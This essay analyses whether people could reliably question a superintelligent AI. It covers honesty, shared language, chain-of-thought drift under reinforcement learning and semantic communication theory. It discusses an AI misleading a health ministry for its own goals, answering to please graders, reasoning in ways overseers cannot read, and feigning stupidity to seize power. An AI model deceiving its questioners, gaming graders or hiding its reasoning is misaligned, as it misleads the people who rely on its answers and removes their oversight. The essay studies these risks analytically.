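# Questioning a superintelligent AI: shared language and reliable answers

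## What it means to question a superintelligent AI

A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. The best chess programs, which no human can beat, do not qualify because they only play chess. A system that outdid the best pharmacologists at pharmacology, the best lawyers at law, and everyone else at their own work would qualify. Nobody has built a superintelligence. The simplest use people have proposed for one is answering questions. A person or an institution (the questioner) asks a question in words, reads the answer and acts on it.

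Suppose a health ministry asks a superintelligent AI whether a new drug will be safe if a billion people take it for twenty years. The ministry cannot check the answer before acting on it. If the drug kills one user in 100,000, it would kill 10,000 of those billion people, but a trial with 30,000 participants would have about a three in four chance of recording no deaths from it. The drug is also too new for anyone to have studied its effects over twenty years. Waiting would show whether the answer was right only after a billion people had taken the drug. If the answer is "no" and the ministry heeds it, nobody will take the drug, so the answer will never be tested.

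The answers to some questions are much easier to check. Someone who asks for the factors of a very long number can multiply the proposed factors together and see whether they produce that number, regardless of who or what supplied them. The ministry, by contrast, has to rely on the system itself for its answer about the drug.

### Terms

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an oracle as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. An oracle could tell the ministry that the drug damages the liver, but it could not cancel the order for the drug. The ministry could also put the same question to an AI that is not an oracle, such as one that runs laboratories and signs contracts. The answer would then be only one of the ways the AI affects what happens next.

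The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. The examples in *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a superintelligent machine so powerful that no other entity could thwart its plans. Such a machine would have no equal to bargain with, so it might have no reason to talk.

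An ontology is the set of things and categories a mind uses to model the world. A medieval physician modelled illness in terms of four humours, while a modern one thinks of receptors and pathogens. If someone asked the modern physician whether a drug would disturb a patient's black bile, the physician couldn't give a straightforward yes or no, even if they wanted to help.

A latent variable is a fact that the questioner cannot observe directly and so cannot use to grade an answer. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI that answers questions about the weather from reports that include temperature, rainfall and wind speed but not sunshine. Developers who have only these reports can reward the AI for correct answers about rainfall, but they cannot check its answers about sunshine in the same way. The AI may still guess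 sunshine well, because sunshine affects the other measurements.

Whether a fact is latent depends on who is asking. Neptune was latent for the astronomers who inferred its existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but not for Johann Galle once he found it with a telescope in September 1846. A system can also know more than its questioner without observing more. Friedl and colleagues describe a drone that streams all its camera and laser-scanner data to a human, who still cannot make out the shapes in the scanner's output. A superintelligence asked about the drug might be in much the same position as the drone. It would have the ministry's own trial records and could not observe the next twenty years, but the ministry hopes it would understand far better what the records imply.

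An answer is truthful if it is true, and honest if it states what the system itself considers most probable. If all the evidence available to the system indicates that the drug is safe and it answers "safe", the answer is honest even if patients start falling ill in year fifteen. If the system considers the drug harmful but answers "safe" because the ministry wants to hear it, and the drug is in fact safe, the answer is truthful but dishonest.

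Friedl and colleagues put the definition of honesty in terms of probability. Let Y be the fact in question and o everything the system has observed. The answer y is honest if

Pr(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr(Y = ŷ | o) for every possible answer ŷ,

where Pr stands for the probabilities in the system's own model of the world, which need not match reality. An honest answer in this sense can be quite weak. Suppose the ministry offers ten ranges for the number of people the drug will seriously harm, and the system gives the likeliest range a probability of 15 per cent. Naming that range is honest, and the system still thinks it 85 per cent likely that the true number lies elsewhere.

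Other definitions are less demanding. *Truthful AI* (2021), a paper on standards for what AI systems assert, counts a system as honest if it avoids asserting anything it does not believe. A system that said nothing about the drug would meet this definition, but its silence would not help a ministry decide what to do. The paper also describes negligent falsehoods, a helpful category between lying and innocent error. A negligent falsehood is a statement that is unacceptably likely to be false, made by a system that could feasibly have understood this. A confident "yes" based on three years of data might well be one.

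All of these definitions of honesty assume that the system has something like a belief. Whether it does is partly an empirical question. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), researchers can sometimes determine from a model's internal workings what it assesses to be true. In other cases they cannot tell what, if anything, it assesses to be true, and honesty then has no operational definition.

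### What has to hold before anyone can rely on the answer

Suppose the system answers the drug question with a plain "yes". The ministry would be justified in acting on that answer only if all of the following were true.

1. The system has a language that the questioner can use. Otherwise the ministry has no way to put the question at all.
2. The words mean the same to both sides. The ministry's "safe" covers birth defects and dependence as well as deaths. If the nearest category in the system's ontology covers only deaths, then the "yes" is about deaths.
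3. The question asks what the questioner intended. An antibiotic might do no harm to the people who take it and still breed resistant bacteria that kill people who never did. A ministry that meant to ask about everyone may have asked only about the takers.
4. The system has no stronger motive than answering truthfully. If releasing the drug serves some goal of the system's, it has a reason to answer "yes" whatever the data show.
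5. The answer reports what the system believes. Training could produce a system with no designs on the ministry at all that has simply learned to give whatever answer its graders would mark as correct.
6. The belief is well founded. The system may sincerely expect the drug to be safe because the trial records left out the patients who fell ill and dropped out.
7. People can understand the answer. The full reply might be that the drug is safe given certain genes, doses and other medicines, in a combination that no official can follow. "Yes" is then what remains after someone has summarised it.

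If any one of these conditions fails, the ministry loses its reason for relying on the answer, though the answer may still be true by luck. The ministry would notice if the system had no usable language, but most failures would not be obvious. The ministry would see the same "yes" whether the system was answering about deaths alone, answering about safety in general, or choosing the answer to please a grader.

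Nobody has measured how likely each of the seven conditions is to hold, but made-up numbers can illustrate how demanding the chain is. If each condition had a 90 per cent chance of holding, independently of the others, all seven would hold about 48 per cent of the time. For all seven to hold 95 per cent of the time, each would need a probability of more than 99 per cent. Independence is a doubtful assumption, however. A system with a reason to mislead also has a reason to exploit vague words, so failures may tend to occur together. For the same individual probabilities, that would make it more likely that all seven conditions hold. Without any assumption about how the failures are related, seven conditions at 90 per cent each could all hold anywhere from 30 to 90 per cent of the time.

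The order of the conditions also matters, because the later ones presuppose the earlier ones. Nobody can tell whether "safe" reports the system's belief without first knowing what "safe" refers to in the system's model. Formal work on honesty tends to assume that some of the earlier conditions already hold. Friedl and colleagues, for example, assume that the developers and the system share a language, that every question refers unambiguously to one variable, and that both sides recognise the same set of variables. They acknowledge these assumptions and ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that maps to nothing in one's model of the world. The definition of an honest answer given above does not apply in that case.

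Even a superintelligence might not satisfy the condition about well-founded belief. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, a system above some threshold of capability guesses correctly every time, so its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. But the theorem applies only where the system is in a position to guess correctly. For the drug, that depends on whether a few years of trial data, together with everything else known about human biology, determine what happens in year fifteen. They may not, and in that case greater intelligence would not help. A very capable system could still report how uncertain it is.

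### Where the question came from

The idea of learning from a machine cleverer than its makers is older than the field of AI safety. Irving John Good, a mathematician at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory, gave talks on it in 1962 and 1963 and published an expanded version as *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design even better machines. It would therefore be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good was already proposing to question a superintelligence about how to control it, a subject on which a wrong answer would be hard to survive.

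Good also argued that the machine would need to handle ordinary language very fluently, or learn to, mainly so that the instructor could teach it rapidly and it could later teach the instructor. He thought it very possible, too, that natural language, or something similar to it, was an essential ingredient of scientific imagination.

Good had another argument for expecting the machine to work with meanings as well as wordings. If people can express each proposition in a hundred different ways, a mind that stores it once, by its meaning, has 100 times fewer propositions to store and 10,000 times fewer associations between pairs of them. Good acknowledged that these numbers were guesses, but the reasoning holds up. The machine's meanings might still differ from human ones, because an efficient set of categories need not include "safe". Good expected the machine to learn semantics from reward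 and correction, much as a child does, which gives some reason to hope that its categories would be similar to ours, at least if people had taught it.

Proposals for machines built to answer questions came later. GreaterWrong's *Oracle AI*, a reference page from the online forums where much of this discussion took place, credits Bostrom with the name "oracle" and roughly divides these systems by the kind of question they take. An advisor answers "what ought we to do?", a question-answerer answers the question put to it, and a predictor uses existing data to assign probabilities to future data. The ministry could use any of them, for example by asking an advisor whether to license the drug or having a predictor forecast hospital admissions from past records. People disagreed from early on about whether such a machine would be safe or have any motive to answer truthfully.

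### The systems of late 2026

Good thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Today's systems converse fluently but don't meet his definition. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that within ten days that month, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, Google released three versions of Gemini 4, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Noam Brown of OpenAI claimed that Astra surpasses top human intelligence in some domains. Even if he is right, that falls well short of surpassing it in virtually all domains.

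People already ask such systems many questions. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) found that the average active business user sent 3.5 times as many weekly requests to the company's large reasoning models in late November as in late April, while requests to all its models grew by a factor of only 1.4.

Fluency is good evidence that these systems have a language people can use, but weaker evidence that they grasp the intended question or that their answers aim at the truth rather than a high mark. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), judged that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but finds it extremely hard to work out what the user wanted. He also thought it very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user intended. He was describing a system that writes perfectly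 good English. This is one writer's assessment within days of a release, and other models may well do better.

Fluency also makes misunderstandings harder to notice. Two people who share only a few words know they may have misunderstood each other, so they check. A system trained on vast amounts of human writing can write the same sentence about liver damage as a pharmacologist would, even if nothing in its model of the world corresponds to what the pharmacologist means. A ministry reading that sentence would have no reason to suspect a problem.

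## Whether the system would have a language and a reason to talk

Today's chatbots speak fluently because their developers trained them on human writing. A superintelligence might come about in some other way, or it might change once it had no further use for people. One argument concludes that it would end up with no language at all:

1. Language serves to coordinate separate minds that know different things.
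2. A singleton has no rival, and so no other mind to coordinate with.
3. A superintelligence that became a singleton would therefore have no reason to develop a language, or to keep one it already had.

If this is right, the health ministry could type in its question about the drug and get nothing back.

The argument treats being able to speak, thinking in language, and wanting to speak as one thing, but one can occur without another. A footballer can describe a pass that she never planned in words. A prisoner under interrogation may think in fluent English and say nothing. The ministry needs a system that is able and willing to speak. It could use one that doesn't think in language, but it would then have less evidence for deciding whether to believe the answer.

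### What language is for

In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis gave the standard model of how signals get their meaning, the signalling game. One player knows something that bears on a second player's choice and can send that player a signal. Suppose a toxicologist knows whether a drug is safe or harmful, and an official who doesn't know must license it or ban it. The toxicologist can hold up a red card or a blue one. Both are better off if the official licenses a safe drug or bans a harmful one.

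At first, the red card doesn't mean "harmful" or anything else. The toxicologist has four ways of matching cards to findings (two of which use the same card for both findings), and the official has four ways of matching decisions to cards, which makes sixteen combinations. The official always decides correctly in only two of them, one where red stands for harmful and blue for safe, and one where the colors are reversed. Once the players settle on either of these, the cards have a meaning, and neither player gains by switching alone.

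The same game shows when signals are useless. If the official can read the toxicology results herself, the cards add nothing. If one person does both jobs, there is nobody to hold a card up to. If the toxicologist profits from every mistake the official makes, the official does best to ignore the cards. But LaCroix (2024) notes in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* that coordination can survive a reasonable amount of conflict between the players' interests.

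Two coloured cards are much simpler than a language, which lets speakers build new messages out of old parts. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (2024), by Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson, reviews the evidence about language itself. The brain areas that process language respond little when people do arithmetic or solve logic puzzles. Some people who have lost nearly all their language to brain damage can still do sums, play chess and work out what causes what. Human languages also have features that make messages easy to send, such as short forms for common words.

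This supports the first premise and suggests that a superintelligence could do all its thinking without words. It is weaker evidence that a mind could do without language altogether. Someone who loses language at fifty has spent decades learning from what other people said and wrote, and keeps much of what they learned.

The philosopher George Herbert Mead held a stronger version of the premise, and *Through a Scanner Darkly* (Bokanga, Lembo and Martin, 2023) applies his account to machines. If one dog bares its teeth and another runs away, the gesture means "run away", whatever the first dog had in mind. The gesture becomes a symbol only when the one making it foresees its effect by seeing itself from the other's point of view. On this account, a mind that had never dealt with another mind would have no symbols.

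The first premise seems about right about where language comes from, but it explains less well why a language stays in use. People write shopping lists and diaries only for themselves, to record what they will later forget. A solitary mind with imperfect memory could use a diary for the same reason.

### Whether a singleton has anyone to talk to

The second premise is weaker, because a singleton has no rivals but can still contain people who talk to each other. One of Bostrom's examples is a democratic world republic, which would have billions of citizens.

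A machine singleton might also consist of many parts or copies, which would know different things. Light takes at least three minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so a copy on Mars would always know things that a copy on Earth could not know yet. Two copies with the same goals but different information are in the same position as the toxicologist and the official, so they would have good reason to signal to each other.

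The messages AI systems sent each other might not be much like language. Jilk (2017), in *Conceptual-Linguistic Superintelligence*, suggests that similar systems could link up far more tightly than people can through speech, so tightly that their memories and purposes would be hard to separate. Copies with identical internals might pass internal states directly to each other, as if one person could hand another a memory.

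Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, describe two earlier experiments on communication between artificial agents. In 2018 Mordatch and Abbeel gave simple agents a set of abstract symbols and rewarded them for reaching goals. The agents started with no language and invented a code whose symbols combined, somewhat as words do. In 2020 Lazaridou and colleagues took models that already had a human language and had them play games in which one player must work out what the other is referring to. The meanings of the words shifted. Both experiments used small, simple networks, but they suggest that separate parts of a system that need each other's information will have some sort of code, which need not be English even if it started as English.

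### Whether it could speak a human language

A system that learned from human text starts out with human language, so the singleton argument can show at most that the system would later lose it. LaCroix doubts that current systems have language in the full sense. He thinks they learn which words plausibly follow others, and the human reader supplies the meaning. But he allows that a merely functional understanding might be enough for some of his purposes. Functional understanding is what matters to the ministry, which needs a system that handles "liver damage" the way someone who understood it would.

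Jilk makes an argument that also covers systems built in other ways. It concerns an intelligence explosion, the sequence Good foresaw in which machines design ever better machines. Jilk claims that every AI in the sequence would need what he calls a conceptual-linguistic faculty, the ability to link words to rich, overlapping stores of experience so that either one calls up the other. For example, the sight of a certain building brings "bank" to mind, and the word "bank" brings to mind money, mortgages and perhaps the smell of an old marble lobby.

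One part of Jilk's argument is that the AI has to build its successors unaided, and most of what people know about building computers is in words, diagrams and tools. An AI that cannot understand words cannot use that knowledge. It might have every equation that contains the speed of light, but to apply them it would need to know what light is, which instruments detect it, and how to recognise those instruments in a cluttered laboratory. It would have to rediscover much of physics and materials science before it could make a better chip. People took about 100,000 years to get that far. Jilk expects a machine to be quicker, but still much too slow for an intelligence explosion.

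The AI also has to keep people from stopping it, which means predicting what they will try. People plan in concepts, and they set traps. In the Second World War the Allies hid that they had broken the Enigma cipher, and an AI that only tracked patterns in behaviour would fall for tricks like that.

Jilk doesn't apply this argument to a superintelligence that people build directly. He can't rule out a shortcut to the necessary knowledge, though he thinks finding one would take extraordinary luck. He also allows that the faculty might be only a module that the AI consults while it does most of its thinking by other means. Such a system could understand the ministry's question perfectly well while doing very little of its reasoning in words.

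Jilk's two reasons also stop applying once an AI has absorbed what people know and nobody is left who could stop it, which is roughly the situation of a singleton. So his argument explains why a singleton would have acquired human language better than it explains why it would keep it. But even with no reason to keep the ability, a superintelligence would save almost nothing by deleting it, since language models small enough to run on a phone write passable English.

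Even a system that had lost human language, or never had it, might be able to learn it from very little data. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, argues this in his short story *That Alien Message* (2008). The story is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to change in brightness, one star per second, each giving a single bit of information. They stop after 4,194,304 bits, or half a megabyte, which is less than a typical phone photo.

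A second batch arrives ten years later, and another every ten years after that. By the time the second arrives, people have worked out that the first may be a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. The later batches confirm this and let physicists infer the laws by which the objects move. Thousands of years later, people realize that some of the objects are creatures that move other objects and make signs with their tentacles. The creatures are trying to teach humanity the word "rock", because they have badly underestimated how much humans can understand.

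Yudkowsky argues that people use only a tiny part of the information in what they see. He claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a video of a falling apple. Such inference has a limit, because each further bit can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. But a few million bits could distinguish an astronomical number of possibilities, so on this reasoning the limit is far above anything people do.

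A story isn't evidence that any real system could do this. The aliens' experiment lasts three of their days, which gives the humans decoding it half a billion years. Enough information may also be present without there being a feasible way to extract it. Still, the story makes it hard to believe that a real superintelligence with access to a library, cameras and willing teachers couldn't learn English. If it started with none of our language, the teachers would need to build a shared code from nothing.

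The story is just as useful on willingness to talk. Its humans understand the aliens long before the aliens suspect it. They can speak to the aliens, but they choose what to say as part of a plan, and they act stupid until they have taken over the aliens' world.

### Whether it would want to talk to people

LaCroix argues that an AI's values cannot robustly match people's unless the two can communicate in language. Asking an AI to do something for you is what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which a principal leaves a task to an agent. LaCroix holds that such problems are basically about one side knowing things the other doesn't. Language can convey information in more detail than any other means of communication.

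He uses a small game to show that good intentions are not enough. One player thinks of a number, and both win a prize if the other guesses it, so they want exactly the same thing. But with ten numbers to choose from, the guesser will be wrong nine times out of ten. Letting the first player say a single word would solve the problem.

Watching people is a poor substitute for asking them, because many different preferences fit the same behaviour. A patient who stops taking a drug may fear the side effects or may have run out of money. Asking is also quicker, which matters if a wrong guess about what someone wants would do serious harm before the pattern in their behaviour became clear.

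The step about conflicting aims is doubtful. LaCroix draws on a result from economics that if the principal knows everything the agent knows, it can offer a contract that makes the agent do what the principal would have done, even if the agent would rather do something else. He infers that conflicting aims alone are not enough to cause trouble, though he grants that the model is idealised. But a contract works by payment or penalty, and a ministry could neither bribe nor punish a singleton, so knowing everything the singleton knew would not give the ministry control over it. LaCroix himself says that language is necessary for matching values but far from sufficient.

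LaCroix's argument gives a superintelligence a reason to talk if it already aims to do what people want. People know things about their own wishes that it doesn't, so it is in a signalling game with them however unequal the players are. A shepherd, for example, can direct her dog by whistling even though the two are far from equal. LaCroix adds that the less two parties have in common, the richer the language they need. A superintelligence would presumably have very little in common with people, so it would need language more than another human would.

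A singleton with no such aim would have had good reason to talk to people while it was gaining power, because they controlled the electricity, hardware and permission it needed. Once nobody could withhold anything from it, that reason would be gone. Whether it kept answering questions would then depend on the goals its training had given it, and high intelligence alone does not settle that. The singleton argument therefore shows that nobody should count on the system's own needs to keep it talking, but not that a superintelligence would be unable to speak.

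### Whether its reasoning would stay in words

Current systems offer some evidence on whether a machine that starts with human language keeps using it. Many of them write out a chain of thought, often pages long, before they answer. This is the most visible part of their working language, the medium in which a system reasons or passes messages between its parts. Much of their recent improvement has come from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model attempts a problem many times, and a program rewards it whenever the final answer is correct. In the simplest version, the reward doesn't depend on whether anyone could follow the reasoning.

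The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, in almost exactly this way and reported the results in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company rewarded the model for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between the right markers. The model's average score on a mathematics competition for American school students rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its reasoning became hard to read, and it sometimes switched between English and Chinese within a single chain of thought.

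For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, the company added a reward equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the intended language. This made the reasoning more readable but slightly reduced performance. In a test on a smaller model, coding scores fell a little while maths scores stayed about the same.

Mixing English and Chinese is a mild form of drift, if it is drift at all. Sullivan and Koller point out that bilingual people do it too. Models can also drift towards a widely used language. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) reports that models revert during reinforcement learning to the language that dominated their original training data. *Think Natively* (2025) describes a model that became more accurate and answered every question in English when it was not rewarded for keeping to the user's language. Speakers of less common languages would notice this drift first. *Hidden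 Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1 kept to the language of the question in English and Chinese, but often failed to in Arabic, Bengali, French, Swahili and Telugu.

A model's choice of language can also change as a side effect of training. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) describes a model that its developers set up to behave differently in two languages. On one set of questions, it answered correctly when it reasoned in English and refused when it reasoned in Chinese, and on a second set it did the opposite. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning on the second set only. The model moved towards reasoning in Chinese on both sets, although no reward depended directly on the language.

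Anyone who reads Chinese can follow reasoning in Chinese. The ministry would have a harder time with a working language that nobody speaks. Sullivan and Koller ask how far training can push a model in that direction, and they define language drift as

LD(π) = E_x [ D_KL( P_HL(· | x) ‖ π(· | x) ) ].

Here x is a question, P_HL gives the probability of each combination of reasoning and answer in human language, and π gives the model's probabilities for the same combinations. D_KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. It grows without limit as the model's probability for something a person might well write approaches zero. E_x is the average over questions.

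They prove that rewarding a model only for correct answers puts no limit on drift, whereas training it to imitate a fixed collection of texts does. They also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model could reach. From this they conclude that keeping a model's reasoning readable will reduce performance at the frontier.

The proof is sound, but this conclusion doesn't follow from it, because the definition of drift counts changes in the answers as well as changes in the language. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90 per cent of the time. A model that writes its reasoning exactly as people do, but gets the answer wrong only 1 per cent of the time, has a drift of 0.14. If it cuts its errors to one in a million, its drift rises to 1.06, though its English has not changed. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the effect can come entirely from the answers. They reply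 that on problems people cannot solve, human-sounding reasoning would tend to lead to wrong answers, so if it leads to right ones, the words must have changed their meaning. That may happen, but the model could also have found a better argument and stated it in plain English, as human mathematicians do when they solve a problem no one else could solve.

Their experiments are more informative about language itself. They took three small models (Llama, Gemma and Qwen, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters) and trained each on school maths problems, five times by reinforcement learning and five times by imitation, for a total of 30 runs. Then they cut each chain of thought short at various points and gave the fragments to other small models, which had to guess the answer without seeing the question. They scored a model's reasoning as more legible when the other models guessed the answer it had given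 more often.

| Model | Accuracy after reinforcement learning | Legibility compared with imitation | The same, with accuracy matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 23% | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| Gemma | 12% | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Qwen | 79% | +0.02 | +0.01 |

Legibility here is the area between two curves, and a negative number means that reinforcement learning made the reasoning harder to follow. Llama and Gemma could hardly do the problems before training, while Qwen could already do most of them. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift appears when a model has to discover a new way of working, not when it only improves an old one. One of the Llama models, for instance, came to confuse the price of a dog with the price of grooming it. Separate runs of Llama and Gemma were also worse at following one another's reasoning after reinforcement learning than after imitation, which suggests that each run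 drifted in its own direction.

If that holds for larger models, it would be a problem for anyone questioning a superintelligence, which would be working on problems that are new to everyone. But the pattern comes from only three models, all of which worked on the same set of problems. The models doing the reading were also very small and might have failed to understand clear English.

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, collected 84,396 chains of thought from 12 openly available models working on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. They showed two much weaker models longer and longer openings of each chain and recorded how often the weaker models then reached the right answer. Reasoning from more accurate models tended to help the weaker models less, with a correlation of −0.39. Allowing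 for the length of the reasoning barely changed this.

There are large exceptions, though. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model, at 81 per cent, but came eleventh out of 12 for helpfulness, while Kimi-K2-Thinking, among the next most accurate at 70 per cent, came first. A chain of thought can also be unhelpful because it skips steps, even if all its words are ordinary. The results therefore show that strong models' chains of thought sometimes don't help weaker readers, but not that the models' language has drifted.

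Roytburg and colleagues left out the leading commercial models because their makers release only summaries of the reasoning. The public evidence on those models is mostly anecdotal. Sullivan and Koller reproduce a fragment of reasoning from tests of OpenAI's GPT-5 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The fragment includes the line "Ear illusions." and makes no sense to a human reader. They also give a much milder example of the style of Anthropic's Claude models, in which "only owners can land" means only owners can merge a code change. Developers rely partly on reading a model's reasoning to see what it is doing, so drift makes oversight harder.

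A working language can also do without words. A language model normally turns its internal state into a word, then reads that word back before taking the next step. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao et al., 2024) describes a model that skips the word and takes its internal state, a long list of numbers, directly as its next input. This model did better than one reasoning in words on a logic task that required planning ahead, but worse on school maths. The model was small and the results were mixed, so the paper shows that reasoning without words is possible, but not that it is generally better. If it did become better, developers would have a strong incentive to use it, and so would a system designing its own successor.

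None of this has to affect the language of the answers. When DeepSeek trained R1 to be helpful, it graded only the final summary that users read, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. This kind of training pushes the answers towards what people like to read and leaves the reasoning much freer to change. The ministry would then get its answer about the drug in perfect English, but the system would have translated it from a working language that nobody at the ministry could read.

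## Establishing communication where no language is shared

Suppose a superintelligence is willing to answer the health ministry's question about the drug but knows no human language, perhaps because its builders used no human text. The ministry and the system can exchange strings of ones and zeros, but nobody has a dictionary for them. The ministry could try different ways of reading the replies until one works, teach the system a language from scratch, or collect its messages and look for a translation that makes sense of them.

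### Trying out interpreters

In *Towards Universal Semantic Communication* (2007), Juba and Sudan proved that trying out interpretations can work for a large class of questions. They published the result as *Universal Semantic Communication I* (2008). In their model, the questioner's computer can toss coins, and its running time can grow no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. The helper has unlimited computing power. The two have agreed only to take turns writing strings of bits.

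The questioner wants a yes or no to a precisely stated problem, such as whether the first player can force a win from some position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. An interpreter here is a program that turns the question into strings for the helper and turns the replies into answers. One interpreter might describe the board row by row and read a reply of "1" as yes. The questioner doesn't know which interpreter suits this helper, so it lists all possible programs, starting with the shortest, and does the following with each:

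1. It runs the interpreter for a limited time and reads the helper's replies through it.
2. It uses the same interpreter to put the helper through an interactive proof, an exchange in which a weak verifier becomes convinced of a claim by questioning a powerful, untrusted prover.
3. If the proof succeeds, it accepts the answer and stops. If not, it moves on, and returns to this interpreter later with a longer time limit.

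This works because the proof gives a false claim almost no chance of passing, however the questioner arrived at it. So an interpreter that passes has almost certainly delivered a true answer, even if it misreads everything else the helper might say.

The theorem covers problems in PSPACE, the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only as a fixed power of the question's length, however long it takes. Hex is one of them, because a computer can work through every possible line of play while storing only one at a time. On a large board this would take far longer than the age of the universe, so the questioner wants help. Hex is also PSPACE-complete, meaning that anyone who could solve it could quickly solve every other problem in PSPACE.

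Juba and Sudan prove that for every PSPACE-complete problem there is a single questioner that gets the right answer from any helpful helper at least two times in three. With such a helper, its average running time grows only as a fixed power of the question's length. Even with an unhelpful helper, it gets a wrong answer at most one time in three. Repeating the procedure makes errors as rare as desired.

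A helper counts as helpful if some questioner with limited computing power could solve the problem with its help, whatever messages came before. It doesn't have to help the questioner actually using it, or even know that this questioner exists. The condition about earlier messages excludes a helper that secretly tosses a coin before each reply and reverses the answer on heads, because nobody can recover the answer without knowing how the coin landed. It also excludes an AI that stops responding for good after one clumsy message, which matters because the ministry would send many clumsy messages.

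A deceptive helper can waste the questioner's time but is very unlikely to get a false answer accepted. The slides for a talk, *Semantic Communication* (2009), call this the "paranoid" view of an unhelpful partner, in which the questioner should end up with either the right answer or a question mark.

This protection covers only problems in PSPACE. For any harder problem, Juba and Sudan show that every questioner fails with at least one helpful helper, provided it might meet helpers using any quickly computable code. Their proof constructs a helper that gives misleading replies to every message of the length this questioner sends, but answers honestly if a message begins with a run of zeros longer than that. The helper still counts as helpful because someone who knew about the zeros could use it. This questioner never finds out about them, so it accepts a wrong answer with no sign of a problem.

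Even a superintelligence would have limited computing power. Juba and Sudan also consider a helper that can solve only some problems but gives evidence the questioner can use to check each solution, just as anyone can check the factors of a number by multiplying them. The questioner can again find a translation that gets it checked solutions to a reasonable share of its problems. This seems closer to what a real AI could offer. However, the questioner can confirm only "yes" answers this way.

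### What the search costs

There are about a million possible interpreters that are 20 bits long and about a trillion that are 40 bits long. At one second each, trying the million would take 12 days and trying the trillion would take 35,000 years. Forty bits is only five characters of text. Even 250 characters would be very short for a translator, and there are about 10⁶⁰² possible programs of that length. The theorem treats the search time as a constant because the length of the interpreter doesn't grow with the length of the question, but for the ministry the search would take up nearly all the time needed to get an answer.

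Juba and Sudan prove that no method can avoid exponential growth in general. Any helper can be modified to ignore every message that doesn't begin with a certain password. The modified helper is still helpful, since someone who knew the password could use it. But a questioner who doesn't know the password gets no reply until it guesses correctly, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible passwords. The result holds unless PSPACE problems are easy for the questioner, who would then need no help. Juba and Sudan use encryption to make a similar argument for the weaker helper. If the helper encrypts its replies, the interpreter has to contain the key, and finding the key takes longer than any fixed power of its length.

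The password argument also shows why silence would be hard to interpret. An AI that refuses to talk looks the same from outside as one that is waiting for the right opening, so the ministry could search for years without learning which it had.

Unlike with a password, shared background can eliminate most of the search for the right interpreter of a real language. Suppose the ministry has reason to give the correct interpreter a probability of one in 1,000. If it tries the likeliest interpreters first, it will need at most 1,000 attempts, because no more than 1,000 interpreters can each have a probability that high. This limit holds even if the interpreter is 40 bits long and so one of about a trillion possibilities. Juba and Sudan (2011) developed this idea in *Efficient Semantic Communication via Compatible Beliefs*, in response to criticism that their original method was inefficient. They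 found that communication becomes efficient if the two sides' beliefs are even slightly compatible.

A helper that expects ordinary questioners has no reason to demand an arbitrary password, and a machine built on Earth would share much with its builders, such as its hardware and perhaps its sensors. But if the ministry made a confident wrong guess about how the system communicates, the right interpreter would be far down the list, and the ministry would see only a long run of failures.

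### Why the questioner has to recognise success

A Hex position contains everything needed to work out who wins, but the safety of a drug depends on facts about human bodies that no statement of the question includes. An interactive proof about the question alone therefore can't show whether a drug is safe.

Goldreich, Juba and Sudan (2011), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication*, extended the method from computational problems to goals of any kind. They add an imaginary referee who watches the exchange and judges whether the questioner has achieved its goal. They use the term "sensing" for the questioner's ability to reach the referee's verdict from what it can observe. In their everyday example, a computer is connected to a printer that expects an unknown format, so it tries one format after another and checks what comes out.

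They prove that if the questioner can sense whether it is making progress, it can achieve its goal with any helper that could have helped somebody achieve it. If the exchange must eventually end, they show that sensing is also necessary. Intuitively, a method that reliably stops at the right moment with any helper already contains a way of recognising success. In exchanges that continue forever, the questioner can sometimes succeed without sensing.

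In a 2009 talk, *A theory of goals*, Juba suggested that the lack of a common language adds no inherent difficulty in most cases of interest. This is plausible if most of those cases are like printing. *Universal Semantic Communication II* (Juba and Sudan, 2009) makes the more careful claim that communication without a common language is feasible if the two sides' goals are verifiable and compatible. The ministry's goal is to avoid licensing a drug that will harm people in year fifteen, and it cannot verify today whether a drug will do so.

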